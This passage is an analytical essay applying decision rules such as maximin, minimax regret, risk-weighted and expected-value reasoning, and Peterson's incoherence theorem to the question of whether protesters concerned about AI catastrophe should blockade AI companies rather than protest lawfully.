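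For the protester, the condition about gains fails even if the benefits of AI are trivial. Maximin guarantees the government a world without the catastrophe, but the protester who follows it can still end up with the catastrophe, at −1,000,000, and nobody could be indifferent to doing better than that. The condition about intolerable alternatives does not justify maximin here either, because the act that maximin selects can end just as intolerably as the act it rejects. Gardiner's principle might therefore support a moratorium, but it does not apply to the blockade. The one-unit preference for lawful protest comes from applying maximin without the conditions that were supposed to make it reasonable.

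### Breaking a tie with leximin

Someone might object that a failed blockade would not make a catastrophe worse, because a day's disruption in a lobby hardly seems to matter if everyone dies. Suppose, then, that the catastrophe has a value of −1,000,000 whether or not the blockade took place. The worst outcomes of blockading and not blockading are then equal, and maximin permits either act.

Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. Harsanyi records that Rawls used the same device for comparing societies, looking first at the worst-off person in each and then at the second-worst-off. For the protester, the outcomes from worst to best are now:

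| Act | Worst | Second-worst | Third-worst | Best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lawful protest only | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 | 100 | 100 |
| One day's blockade | −1,000,000 | −1 | −1 | 99 |

Leximin selects the blockade because its second-worst outcome is far better than that of lawful protest. The rule counts an outcome once for every state in which it occurs, and catastrophe occurs in two states under lawful protest but in only one under the blockade.

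The argument that a catastrophe would absorb the harm done by a blockade is not very strong. A receptionist who could not get to work lost that day, and a later catastrophe would not undo the loss. A more plausible argument is that nobody could value a catastrophe precisely enough for one unit of harm to matter. But if a difference of one unit always counts as a tie, then a second day of blockading ties with the first, a third ties with the second, and after a thousand days the protesters have imposed a thousand units of harm, none of which counted when it was added. Leximin supports the blockade only if the protester ignores a harm that maximin treats as decisive, and neither treatment is very convincing.

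### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed another rule, minimax regret, in a 1951 review of Wald's book. Dominitz and Manski explain that Savage objected to the pessimism of considering only the worst cases. His rule looks at how far each act falls short of the best available act in each state, and chooses the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. This shortfall is called regret. The regret of act c in state s is max w(d, s) − w(c, s), where the maximum ranges over all available acts d.

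With the original figures, in which a failed blockade still adds its cost to the catastrophe, the protester's regrets are:

| State of the world | Lawful protest only | One day's blockade |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous and decisive | 999,999 | 0 |
| Dangerous, not decisive | 0 | 1 |
| Safe and decisive | 0 | 101 |
| Safe, not decisive | 0 | 1 |
| Largest regret | 999,999 | 101 |

Minimax regret selects the blockade. If AI is dangerous and the blockade would not be decisive, the catastrophe happens either way, so neither choice creates much regret. The rule gives weight to the states in which the protester's choice makes a large difference, and that difference is largest by far when only a blockade would prevent the catastrophe.

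Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, warns that people often confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two give the same answer only in special cases. The government's choice is one of those cases. The largest regret from a moratorium is 100, if AI is safe, and the largest regret from continued development is 1,000,000, if AI is dangerous, so both rules lead to the moratorium. They give different answers only when the protester is choosing instead of the government.

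Minimax regret can favor a less drastic action than maximin does. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, discuss a doctor who must either keep a patient under observation or treat the patient aggressively without knowing whether the patient is ill. Suppose perfect health is worth 1, untreated illness 0, and aggressive treatment 0.8 in either case because of its side effects. If the chance of illness is between 5 and 25 per cent, the expected value of observation is between 0.75 and 0.95. Maximin favors treatment because 0.8 is higher than observation's lowest expected value of 0.75. Minimax regret favors observation because it can fall short of treatment by at most 0.05, whereas treatment can fall short of observation by as much as 0.15.

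Manski's *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) contrasts maximin with minimax regret more starkly. A planner knows how much welfare the current policy produces, but knows only how many people would prefer a proposed alternative. A planner using maximin always keeps the current policy because the alternative could turn out worse, whereas one using minimax regret switches if a large enough share of people prefer the alternative. Maximin selects the option with the better worst outcome, which need not be the status quo. With AI, the status quo is to continue development, but the moratorium has the better worst outcome.

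Minimax regret is thus the most favorable of these rules to the blockade. But this result depends on including the state in which AI is dangerous and the blockade is decisive. If that state does not belong in the table, minimax regret favors not blockading.

### Deciding which states belong in the table

Maximin and minimax regret require judgements about what is possible, even though they do not use probabilities. In their paper on superintelligence, Dominitz and Manski emphasize that the same rule can lead to very different choices when the list of possible states changes. They warn against both "incredible certitude", which is confidence that the evidence does not support, and the opposite error of a nihilism that disregards credible information and treats far too much as possible. They accept that requiring the list to be "realistic" leaves the standard vague, because that word is itself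 vague.

Disputes about AI often involve what Manski calls dueling certitudes, in which people make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. For example, one person is sure that frontier AI will kill everyone, while another is sure that it is an ordinary technology. When the evidence cannot settle which theory is right, Manski advises looking for an act that is reasonable under all of them instead of choosing one. He and his colleagues have applied minimax regret to climate policy in this way, using six prominent climate models without assuming that any one of them was correct.

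In their 2026 paper, Dominitz and Manski try to soften the line between possible and impossible states by giving each state a degree of membership, from 0 to 1, in the set of possible states. These degrees are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. Dominitz and Manski multiply each state's values or regrets by its degree and then apply the familiar rules. Weighted minimax regret passes their tests of reasonableness, but weighted maximin often fails them.

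Weighted maximin can fail in the government's choice. Suppose officials are certain that AI is safe, so they give the dangerous state a membership of 0. Continued development is then obviously better, by 100 to 0. But multiplying its value in the dangerous state, −1,000,000, by 0 gives 0, which becomes its worst weighted outcome. The worst weighted outcome of a moratorium is also 0. Weighted maximin therefore ranks the policies as equal, because it still counts a state that officials consider impossible.

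Weighted minimax regret handles this case correctly. If the safe state has a membership of 1, the rule selects the moratorium only when the dangerous state's membership is above one in ten thousand. At that threshold, 1,000,000 times the membership equals the 100 units that a moratorium might forgo.

For the protester, the doubtful states are those in which the blockade is decisive. If those states have a small membership and the others have a membership of 1, weighted minimax regret selects the blockade whenever the small membership exceeds about one in a million. This low threshold is not strong support for blockading, because it is hard to imagine how anyone could tell whether a state deserves a membership of one in a million or one in ten million. Dominitz and Manski regard it as an open question whether real decision-makers will find the concept useful, and they plan to study it.

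They also consider dangers that nobody has thought to list. A decision-maker can add a "residual state", a catch-all for undescribed possibilities, and set bounds on how much better or worse each act might be in that state. Precaution then means favoring an option with well-understood consequences over one exposed to unpleasant surprises. Suppose officials can't describe any particular way AI could go wrong, and put the regret of a moratorium at 100. If they give the residual state a membership of 0.01 and think continued development could be up to 50,000 worse than a moratorium in that state, the weighted regret of continued development is 500, so they should choose the moratorium.

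This is a better account of precaution than one that considers only the worst case, because the officials have to state how seriously they take unknown dangers. But it suits governments better than protesters. A well-enforced moratorium may be the more predictable policy, but a blockade is not obviously more predictable than a lawful march, and the bounds would have to allow for unexpected harm from the blockade too.

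### Ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on worst cases. One is ambiguity aversion, in which a person who cannot assign precise probabilities decides as if they were unfavorable. For example, an ambiguity-averse person might prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than on one with an unknown mixture. The other is risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. Someone who prefers a certain $40 to a fair coin toss for $100 may be avoiding risk.

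If ambiguity aversion is the reason for halting AI, the case could disappear once researchers could reliably measure the danger, even if they found a substantial chance of catastrophe. A risk-avoidant person could still favor a halt then. Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle because it identifies the ethical facts that matter to the principle's supporters. This seems right about AI protesters, who object to companies gambling with people's lives and would hardly be reassured by knowing the exact odds.

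Ambiguity aversion is also awkward for a protester because two probabilities are unknown. Pessimism about whether AI is safe makes a halt more attractive, but pessimism about whether a blockade would be decisive makes the blockade less attractive. A protester who cannot rule out that the blockade has no chance of being decisive, and who decides as if it had none, will stay with lawful protest.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, states risk avoidance as an exact rule. A person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function is the probability itself, the result is expected utility. A risk-avoidant person uses a function that gives improvements less weight, such as the square of the probability.

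In Buchak's example, a successful career in music is worth 10, a successful career in law 1, and failure in either 0. The chance of success is 10 per cent in music and 99 per cent in law. Music has the higher expected utility, by 1 to 0.99. If we square the probabilities, law scores higher, by about 0.98 to 0.1. Buchak considers either choice reasonable, because rationality does not require a single attitude to risk. But she thinks some attitudes are too cautious, such as one that would favour law even if the chance of success in music were 98 per cent.

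In the government's choice, ordinary expected utility favors a moratorium if the chance that AI is dangerous is above about one in ten thousand. Buchak's rule with squared probabilities lowers that threshold to about one in twenty thousand. Unlike maximin, her rule permits development when the chance of danger is small enough, and larger benefits from development would raise the threshold.

Buchak adds that when decision-makers choose for others without knowing how they feel about risk, they should presume as much caution as a reasonable person could have. She uses this principle to argue for costly measures against climate change, since future people cannot be asked. The same argument applies to AI, because developers expose billions of people to a danger they never agreed to.

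Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, argues that risk avoidance and ambiguity aversion can each give a donor good reason to split money between charities. A large movement might similarly divide its efforts between lawful campaigning and a few blockades, though only if the blockades don't damage the campaigning. A protester with only one day to spend can't divide their efforts this way.

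Under risk avoidance, one unit of disruption would also no longer settle the protester's choice, because every outcome carries some weight. But Buchak's rule needs probabilities, so a risk-avoidant protester would have to estimate both how likely AI is to be dangerous and how likely a blockade is to stop it.

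## Weighing a blockade by expected value

Expected-value weighing needs the same two estimates as Buchak's rule but gives no extra weight to bad outcomes. The protester chooses the act with the higher expected value. Risk managers commonly use a similar approach. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, note that the international standard ISO 31000 recommends ranking risks by their impact weighted by likelihood.

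### The break-even point

To compare the two acts in the four-state example, take the difference between them in each state and multiply it by the probability of that state. The blockade's advantage over lawful protest is:

999,999 × P(dangerous and decisive) − P(dangerous, not decisive) − 101 × P(safe and decisive) − P(safe, not decisive)

The four probabilities add up to 1, so this simplifies to 1,000,000 × P(dangerous and decisive) − 100 × P(safe and decisive) − 1. The blockade subtracts 1 unit of value whatever happens. It saves 1,000,000 if it stops a dangerous technology and forgoes 100 if it stops a safe one.

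If the chance of stopping a safe technology is tiny, blockading and not blockading have the same expected value when P(dangerous and decisive) is about one in a million. The blockade's expected value is higher by about 9 when that probability is one in 100,000, and lower by about 0.9 when it is one in ten million.

That probability combines the chance that AI is dangerous with the chance that one day's blockade would stop it everywhere. If these are independent, the break-even points are roughly:

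| Chance that AI is dangerous | Chance of being decisive at which the blockade breaks even |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 5% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 25% | 1 in 250,000 |
| 75% | 1 in 750,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 990,000 |

Someone who is almost sure of catastrophe can therefore accept a blockade with about one-twentieth of the chance of success needed by someone who puts the danger at 5 per cent. Sincere guesses about the chance that a blockade would be decisive can differ much more. One person might say one in a thousand and another one in a billion. Suppose a campaign of 1,000 blockades has a 1 per cent chance of winning a worldwide halt, and each blockade contributes equally. Each one then has a one-in-100,000 chance of being decisive, and if the danger is 10 per cent, the campaign breaks even.

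The chance that AI is dangerous and the chance that a blockade would help stop it may not be independent. Serious accidents would be evidence of danger and would also make the public more willing to listen to protesters, which strengthens the case for a blockade. But reckless competition between companies could make AI both more dangerous and harder to stop.

The break-even point also depends on the value assigned to a catastrophe, and a million is arguably far too low. Suppose a blockade takes a day from each of 500 people, and a catastrophe takes 40 years of life from each of eight billion. Counted in days, the catastrophe is more than 200 billion times as bad as the blockade, so the break-even probability falls below one in 200 billion. A known objection to expected value is that tiny probabilities of huge harms would then dominate every decision. Stakes this large also make the harm of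 the disruption almost irrelevant to the protester's decision, which then depends on whether a blockade makes a catastrophe less or more likely.

### Expert estimates of catastrophe

The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. A protester who trusted every respondent equally would use the mean, because expected value averages over the estimates, but a minority of very high answers makes the mean more than three times the median.

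Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating estimates from their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that 10 per cent is right.

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of risk from AI over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities if companies and governments continued their existing practices. But "catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses,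 so a very expensive cyberattack could meet the definition and still be nothing like the catastrophe in the four-state example.

Groups that work on AI risk tend to give higher figures. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competition between AI developers, uses as its main figure a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. This estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As a more cautious alternative, the paper uses 25 per cent, which another group, Samotsvety Forecasting, gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The paper notes that the first figure should be higher because only that one assumes full speed.

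In the example, "dangerous" means that continued development ends in catastrophe. Most surveys instead ask how likely a catastrophe is overall, and a respondent may give a low answer partly because they expect governments to step in. A protester who used that answer in the calculation would understate the danger of continued development.

Results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a mean of 50.5 per cent among the audience at Harvard University before the event. The paper attributes the difference from the researchers' 16.2 per cent partly to self-selection and partly to the word "unimpeded", which it added to the question.

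An open-ended survey question can give a different impression. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and existential threat was not a main concern. This is compatible with the other surveys, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. A modest estimate also does not imply support for carrying on as before. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

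Some critics doubt that these numbers mean much. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) replied that such a figure sounds scientific and lends the claim authority but has no data behind it. Saeri and colleagues likewise caution that their percentages summarize expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

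Shendruk is right that nobody has derived these figures from a record of past cases. But a protester who refuses to use any number still has to choose between the march and the blockade, and the table of break-even points shows how much that choice depends on the number. People disagree widely about the danger, but this moves the break-even point less than their disagreement about what a blockade can achieve.

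### How much a blockade could delay

The four-state example doesn't include any benefit from the blockade slowing AI development. If extra time would make AI safer, a short delay could have some value even if no halt followed.

For comparison, in late 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small because the company's other research continues.

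Measures that slow the research itself do more. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. Lifland expects that this policy, if continued throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

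If the effect scales in proportion, a one-day pause in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by an hour or two. Blocking a lobby would probably delay them much less, because the computers that train the models are elsewhere and many employees can work from home.

Even a small delay could be worth the disruption. Suppose the danger is 10 per cent and an extra year would halve it. On the example's scale, that year is worth 50,000 units, or about 137 units a day if the benefit accrues evenly. Leaving aside the benefits of AI that a delay would postpone, the benefit of a blockade would outweigh the disruption if it delayed dangerous capabilities by just over ten minutes. A blockade that only inconveniences office staff might not cause even that much delay.

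The assumption that time reduces the danger is also questionable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. The second danger depends on how far developers advance, not how fast, so a delay reduces it only if somebody uses the time to learn how to make the next model safer. A blockade gives safety researchers more time only if it holds up the other researchers and not them. The two groups may well work in the same building, in which case a blockade could delay safety research too.

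A blockade could achieve far more by helping to bring about regulation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* starts from a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe when companies race each other, and calculates that it would fall to 5.8 per cent if they all followed a common rule. On the example's scale, that difference of about 69 percentage points is worth 690,000 units. The blockade's expected benefit would then equal its harm if it raised the chance of such a rule by one in 690,000. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the paper puts the difference at 21 points, and the blockade would have to raise the chance of a rule by about one in 210,000.

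### How disruption changes support for a cause

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which participants learned about protests by various movements, including campaigns for animal rights and against abortion. Some protests used moderate tactics, while others blocked highways or vandalized property. Participants supported a movement less when it used the more extreme tactics, apparently because they saw those tactics as immoral and so identified less with the protesters.

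However, a disruptive group may lose support while helping other groups in its movement. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested it in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), with two online experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. When one group used radical tactics, participants became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, which looked more reasonable by comparison.

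Some evidence from outside the laboratory points to the same effect. In November 2022 the campaign group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to about 53 per cent, and people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased tended to become more supportive. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events that month could explain part of the rise.

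None of these studies concerned AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the same disagreement within the AI safety movement. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab, who worked on the M25 study, told Transformer that radical tactics can raise an issue's profile for everyone or tarnish a whole movement, particularly if they turn violent. Rogers cited Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. The writer Anton Leicht fears that reasonable AI safety organisations will suffer from being associated with protesters the public sees as cranks.

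A radical flank can help only if the public can tell the moderates from the radicals. Climate campaigning has had decades to produce well-known moderate groups such as Friends of the Earth. In AI safety, PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, but few people could say how it differs from Stop AI.

The four-state example ignores the chance that a blockade backfires, and including it can reverse the result. Let b be the probability that AI is dangerous and the blockade prevents a halt that lawful protest would have brought about. This reduces the blockade's advantage by 1,000,000 × b. If a blockade has a three-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and a four-in-a-million chance of preventing a halt that would have averted one, its expected value is about 2 units lower than that of lawful protest. No survey could detect the difference between those two chances. The experiments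 show that backlash and benefit both occur, but they measure attitudes to groups, and a three-point rise in support for a charity cannot easily be converted into a probability of a moratorium.

### The argument over the OpenAI barricades

People worried about AI have argued over this calculation online. An organizer of the barricades at OpenAI presented the plan on a forum and spent much of the post arguing that AI had a 99 per cent chance of causing extinction. A reader who broadly agreed about the danger objected that the post left others to work out the value of disruptive protest.

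The organizer conceded the point and said there was no time to write up a full theory of change. But civil disobedience had worked before, the organizer said, citing Just Stop Oil's campaign and the 1963 children's march against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. One could then ask how the AI case was similar and different.

The reader's objection was good. Raising the estimate of danger from 10 to 99 per cent makes a blockade about ten times as valuable, but its value may change a thousandfold depending on whether it can be decisive. The historical examples help only a little, because the organizer chose them for their success. Estimating how often blockades work would also require counting the forgotten ones.

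In an earlier discussion, a supporter of direct action sketched how it might work. Disruption would bring publicity and outrage, which would force people to think about a danger they had ignored, and the change in opinion would eventually lead governments to impose a moratorium. The supporter thought a worldwide moratorium on AI might be easier to win than one on new fossil fuel licences, because fewer companies develop AI and they might have less power. The claim about power is less plausible now that AI companies and their investors spend so much money on politics.

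A sceptic replied that blockades could make OpenAI's engineers hostile to safety work, polarize the public and make the subject look like science fiction. The sceptic argued that climate protests were less likely to do such harm, because experts already agreed that carbon emissions were harmful and because there had been so many climate protests that one more would have little effect on the tone of the debate. The sceptic added that a clumsy climate policy would still cut some emissions, while a clumsy AI policy might achieve nothing. The supporter answered that this was a reason to seek competent policies, and that people could favor a moratorium without expecting extinction.

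The sceptic also raised the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 people independently consider a blockade that would in fact do harm, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. Whoever acts will tend to be the one who most overestimated the benefits. The sceptic advised consulting a larger group and taking its doubts seriously. This is sensible for anyone whose case rests on a difference of a few in a million, although requiring general agreement would have ruled out many protests that people now admire.

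### Ruin and averages

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors reject expected value as a way to weigh the worst dangers, arguing that averages are misleading when a loss is permanent. If an activity has a probability p of causing ruin each time, and people repeat it n times, the chance of ruin at some point is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a risk of one in 10,000 each time, the chance of ruin over 10,000 repetitions is about 63 per cent.

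A gambler's bet shows why the average can hide this. Suppose a gambler stakes everything ten times in a row, each time with an even chance of tripling the money or losing it all. The expected result is nearly 58 times the original sum, but only because of an enormous win that has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. Otherwise the gambler ends with nothing, because a single loss ends the game.

Taleb and his co-authors limit the argument to harm that is both irreversible and able to spread through a whole system. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local, recoverable harms. A catastrophe caused by AI would clearly meet both conditions, and companies take the risk again whenever they train a more powerful model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a closely related formula. If the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI is 1 per cent a month, the chance of losing it within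 a year is about 11 per cent.

Ruin becomes nearly certain in the long run only if the risk stays about the same or falls too slowly. If the first model carries a 1 per cent risk and each later one half the risk of its predecessor, the total never reaches 2 per cent, however many models follow. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it is a mistake to see AI development as rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, since the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments. This is fair, but it does not show that the risk is falling, and more capable models could just as well be more dangerous than their predecessors.

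Defenders of expected value can accept the formula and still deny that ruin calls for a different rule. They think the gambler's mistake is to value only money. If he also counted destitution as a terrible outcome, with all the later opportunities it takes away, the bet would have a negative expected value. The same reasoning applies to AI. The expected-value threshold for a moratorium is already low, at about one in ten thousand, and it would fall to one in ten million if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse.

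This reply works as long as someone can estimate the probability of ruin and put a finite value on it. Taleb and his co-authors distrust such estimates and hold that doubt about the models is a reason for more caution. But treating ruin as infinitely bad would not help the protester. Neither the march nor the blockade rules out catastrophe, so both would have an expected value of minus infinity, and the calculation could not rank them.

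Repeating the blockade doesn't help either. If each attempt has a one-in-ten-million chance of averting a catastrophe, a thousand attempts have a chance of about one in ten thousand. The expected benefit is then 100 units, while the thousand days of disruption do 1,000 units of harm.

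## Is the precautionary principle incoherent?

Taleb and his co-authors refuse to average the worst dangers against ordinary benefits, and anyone who agrees with them needs another way to compare acts. A natural precautionary rule is to choose whichever act makes catastrophe less likely. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), Martin Peterson proved that rules of this kind conflict with principles that most decision theorists accept.

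Peterson proved that nobody can consistently accept the precautionary principle together with certain other conditions on rational preference. This is the technical sense of "incoherent" used here, and it differs from the informal charge in Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong precaution forbids every option. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) suggests that "inconsistent with other conditions" would be more accurate. Either the principle or at least one of the other conditions has to be rejected, and the dispute is about which.

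### Peterson's conditions

Peterson considers acts that might end in a "fatal" outcome, one worse than some cut-off. The decision-maker can judge that one outcome is worse or more likely than another, but has no numbers for how bad or how likely they are. X ≻ Y means the decision-maker prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y means they are indifferent, and X ≽ Y means X is at least as good as Y. L(X) is how likely X is to end in a fatal outcome, and it need only be a place in a ranking.

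Peterson's simpler theorem combines a rule he calls PP(α) with a condition called covariance. Under PP(α), if L(Y) > L(X), then X ≻ Y, and if L(X) = L(Y), then X ∼ Y. Under covariance, if an act is more likely to lead to a bad outcome q than to a better outcome p, then the same act with p and q swapped, so that the better outcome is likelier, is preferable to the original.

The two conditions clash when catastrophes differ in size. Suppose policy Y has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people and a 2 per cent chance of killing a billion, while policy X has those chances reversed. Each has a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, so PP(α) gives X ∼ Y. But X makes the smaller catastrophe the more likely one, so covariance gives X ≻ Y. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that this clash arises without the further conditions Peterson used. A defender of precaution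 can avoid it without giving up much by dropping the demand for indifference, since few people think all catastrophes are equally bad.

Peterson's other theorem is more threatening, because it uses a much weaker version of precaution. It has four conditions:

- Precaution, or PP(δ): if L(Y) is sufficiently greater than L(X), then X ≻ Y. This applies only when the two possible catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
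- Archimedes: suppose X′ is like X except that a non-fatal outcome b has become more likely relative to a better non-fatal outcome a. Then there is an act X″, like X′ but with L(X″) lower by some non-negligible amount, such that X″ ∼ X.
- Dominance: if X(s) ≽ Y(s) in every state of the world s, then it is not the case that Y ≻ X. An act that does at least as well whatever happens cannot be the less preferred one.
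- Total order: for any two acts, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, and if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. The ranking covers every pair of acts and has no cycles.

Peterson's wording of total order also requires preferences to be asymmetric. Stewart points out that this would rule out indifference, so Peterson presumably meant the version above.

Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, illustrates Archimedes, the least familiar condition, with an example about fevers, headaches and death. If a patient becomes more likely to have a fever rather than a headache, their prospects get slightly worse, but some reduction in the risk of death would exactly compensate. Peterson regards Archimedes, dominance and total order as fundamental to rational choice and concludes that the precautionary principle must be abandoned.

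### How small trade-offs lead to a contradiction

Suppose one policy on frontier AI carries a 1.00001 per cent chance of catastrophe and brings large benefits, while another carries a 1 per cent chance and brings almost none. The difference in risk is one in ten million. A rule that always minimises the chance of catastrophe selects the second policy, even if the first would also end cancer and poverty. This conflicts with the idea behind Archimedes, that a large enough gain can outweigh a small enough added risk. On the scale of the four-state example, where a catastrophe counts as −1,000,000, the added risk lowers the expected value by only 0.1 units.

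PP(δ) seems to avoid this result, because 0.00001 percentage points is presumably not a "sufficient" difference. But Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that the contradiction returns when trade-offs are repeated. With figures added, the proof runs like this:

1. Start with a policy X₁ that has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Add 0.00001 percentage points of risk and enough benefit to make up for it. The new policy X₂ is at least as good as X₁.
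2. Do the same to X₂ to get X₃, and continue. Each policy is at least as good as the one before.
3. After 100,000 steps the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent. By transitivity, the last policy is at least as good as X₁.
4. Suppose a full percentage point counts as a sufficient difference. PP(δ) then requires the decision-maker to prefer X₁ to the last policy, which contradicts step 3.

If 0.00001 points seems too small to matter, larger steps produce the same contradiction in fewer moves. The proof also works without dominance and with a weaker form of Archimedes, in which the benefits at least make up for the added risk.

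That weakening answers an objection from Daniel Steel. People who reason with rough categories such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence" cannot say which gain would exactly balance a given increase in risk, and Steel thought it arbitrary to require them to. Stefánsson's version requires only that some gain would be enough to make up for the increase.

The steps do need a minimum size. Someone could sort risks into bands one percentage point wide, always prefer a lower band, and trade risk against benefits freely within each band. This ranking is transitive and respects PP(δ), and from any starting point it allows a little more risk in exchange for a large enough gain. But the permitted increase shrinks to almost nothing near the top of a band. The Archimedes condition requires the change in risk to be non-negligible, which excludes this ranking as long as there is some smallest amount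 that counts. The bands would be hard to defend anyway, since nobody could explain why moving from 1.99999 to 2 per cent matters so much more than moving from 1.5 to 1.6.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of Peterson's theorem but disputes its premises. Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem responded in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

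One objection is that the theorem presupposes a list of the possible outcomes. Precaution may matter most when nobody has such a list, as when people used chlorofluorocarbons without suspecting they would damage the ozone layer. Peterson replied that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows and requires only that outcomes could be ranked by likelihood and desirability, for instance if more information arrived. Boyer-Kassem accepted this for likelihoods but not for desirability, because some outcomes may remain incomparable however much anyone learns. The objection has less force for AI than for the ozone layer, because protesters can name the outcome they fear even though nobody can list every way AI might go wrong.

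Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to the Archimedes assumption. People who accept the precautionary principle think some outcomes are so bad that even enormous benefits cannot compensate for risking them. The Archimedes assumption is that benefits can compensate, so of course the two conflict. Boyer-Kassem also considers it unfair to assume in general that an economic gain in one place can balance the loss of lives in another.

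Peterson conceded that the intuition behind the Archimedes condition conflicts with precaution. Boyer-Kassem concluded that the theorem cannot prove anyone incoherent, since people who believe in precaution never accepted that condition. On this reading, the theorem only shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis.

At least one form of the precautionary principle seems coherent: a rule that always minimises the chance of catastrophe and uses ordinary benefits only to break ties. This rule ranks every pair of acts, has no cycles and respects dominance. It violates the Archimedean axiom, which implies that a small enough added risk of catastrophe is worth taking for an ordinary benefit, but violating that axiom is not a contradiction. Logic alone can't settle whether anyone should follow the rule, because that depends on values.

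The remaining objection is that PP(δ) compares acts only by their most likely fatal outcome. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. To add some figures, suppose the first method kills the repair team in a single state, which has a probability of 10 per cent. The second kills them in nine states, each with a probability of 4 per cent, or 36 per cent in total. PP(δ) compares 10 with 4 and can select the second method, even though it is far more likely to kill the team. If the nine states are merged into one, PP(δ) selects the first method.

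Peterson replied that the merged description is better, and that familiar decision rules can also depend on how someone describes a problem. Boyer-Kassem answered that Peterson gave no reason why it is better, and that the nine states might involve different accidents, which could not simply be merged. Stefánsson replies more convincingly by applying PP(δ) only where each act has one possible fatal outcome. If the full precautionary principle implies PP(δ) in those simple cases, a contradiction in them is still a problem for the full principle.

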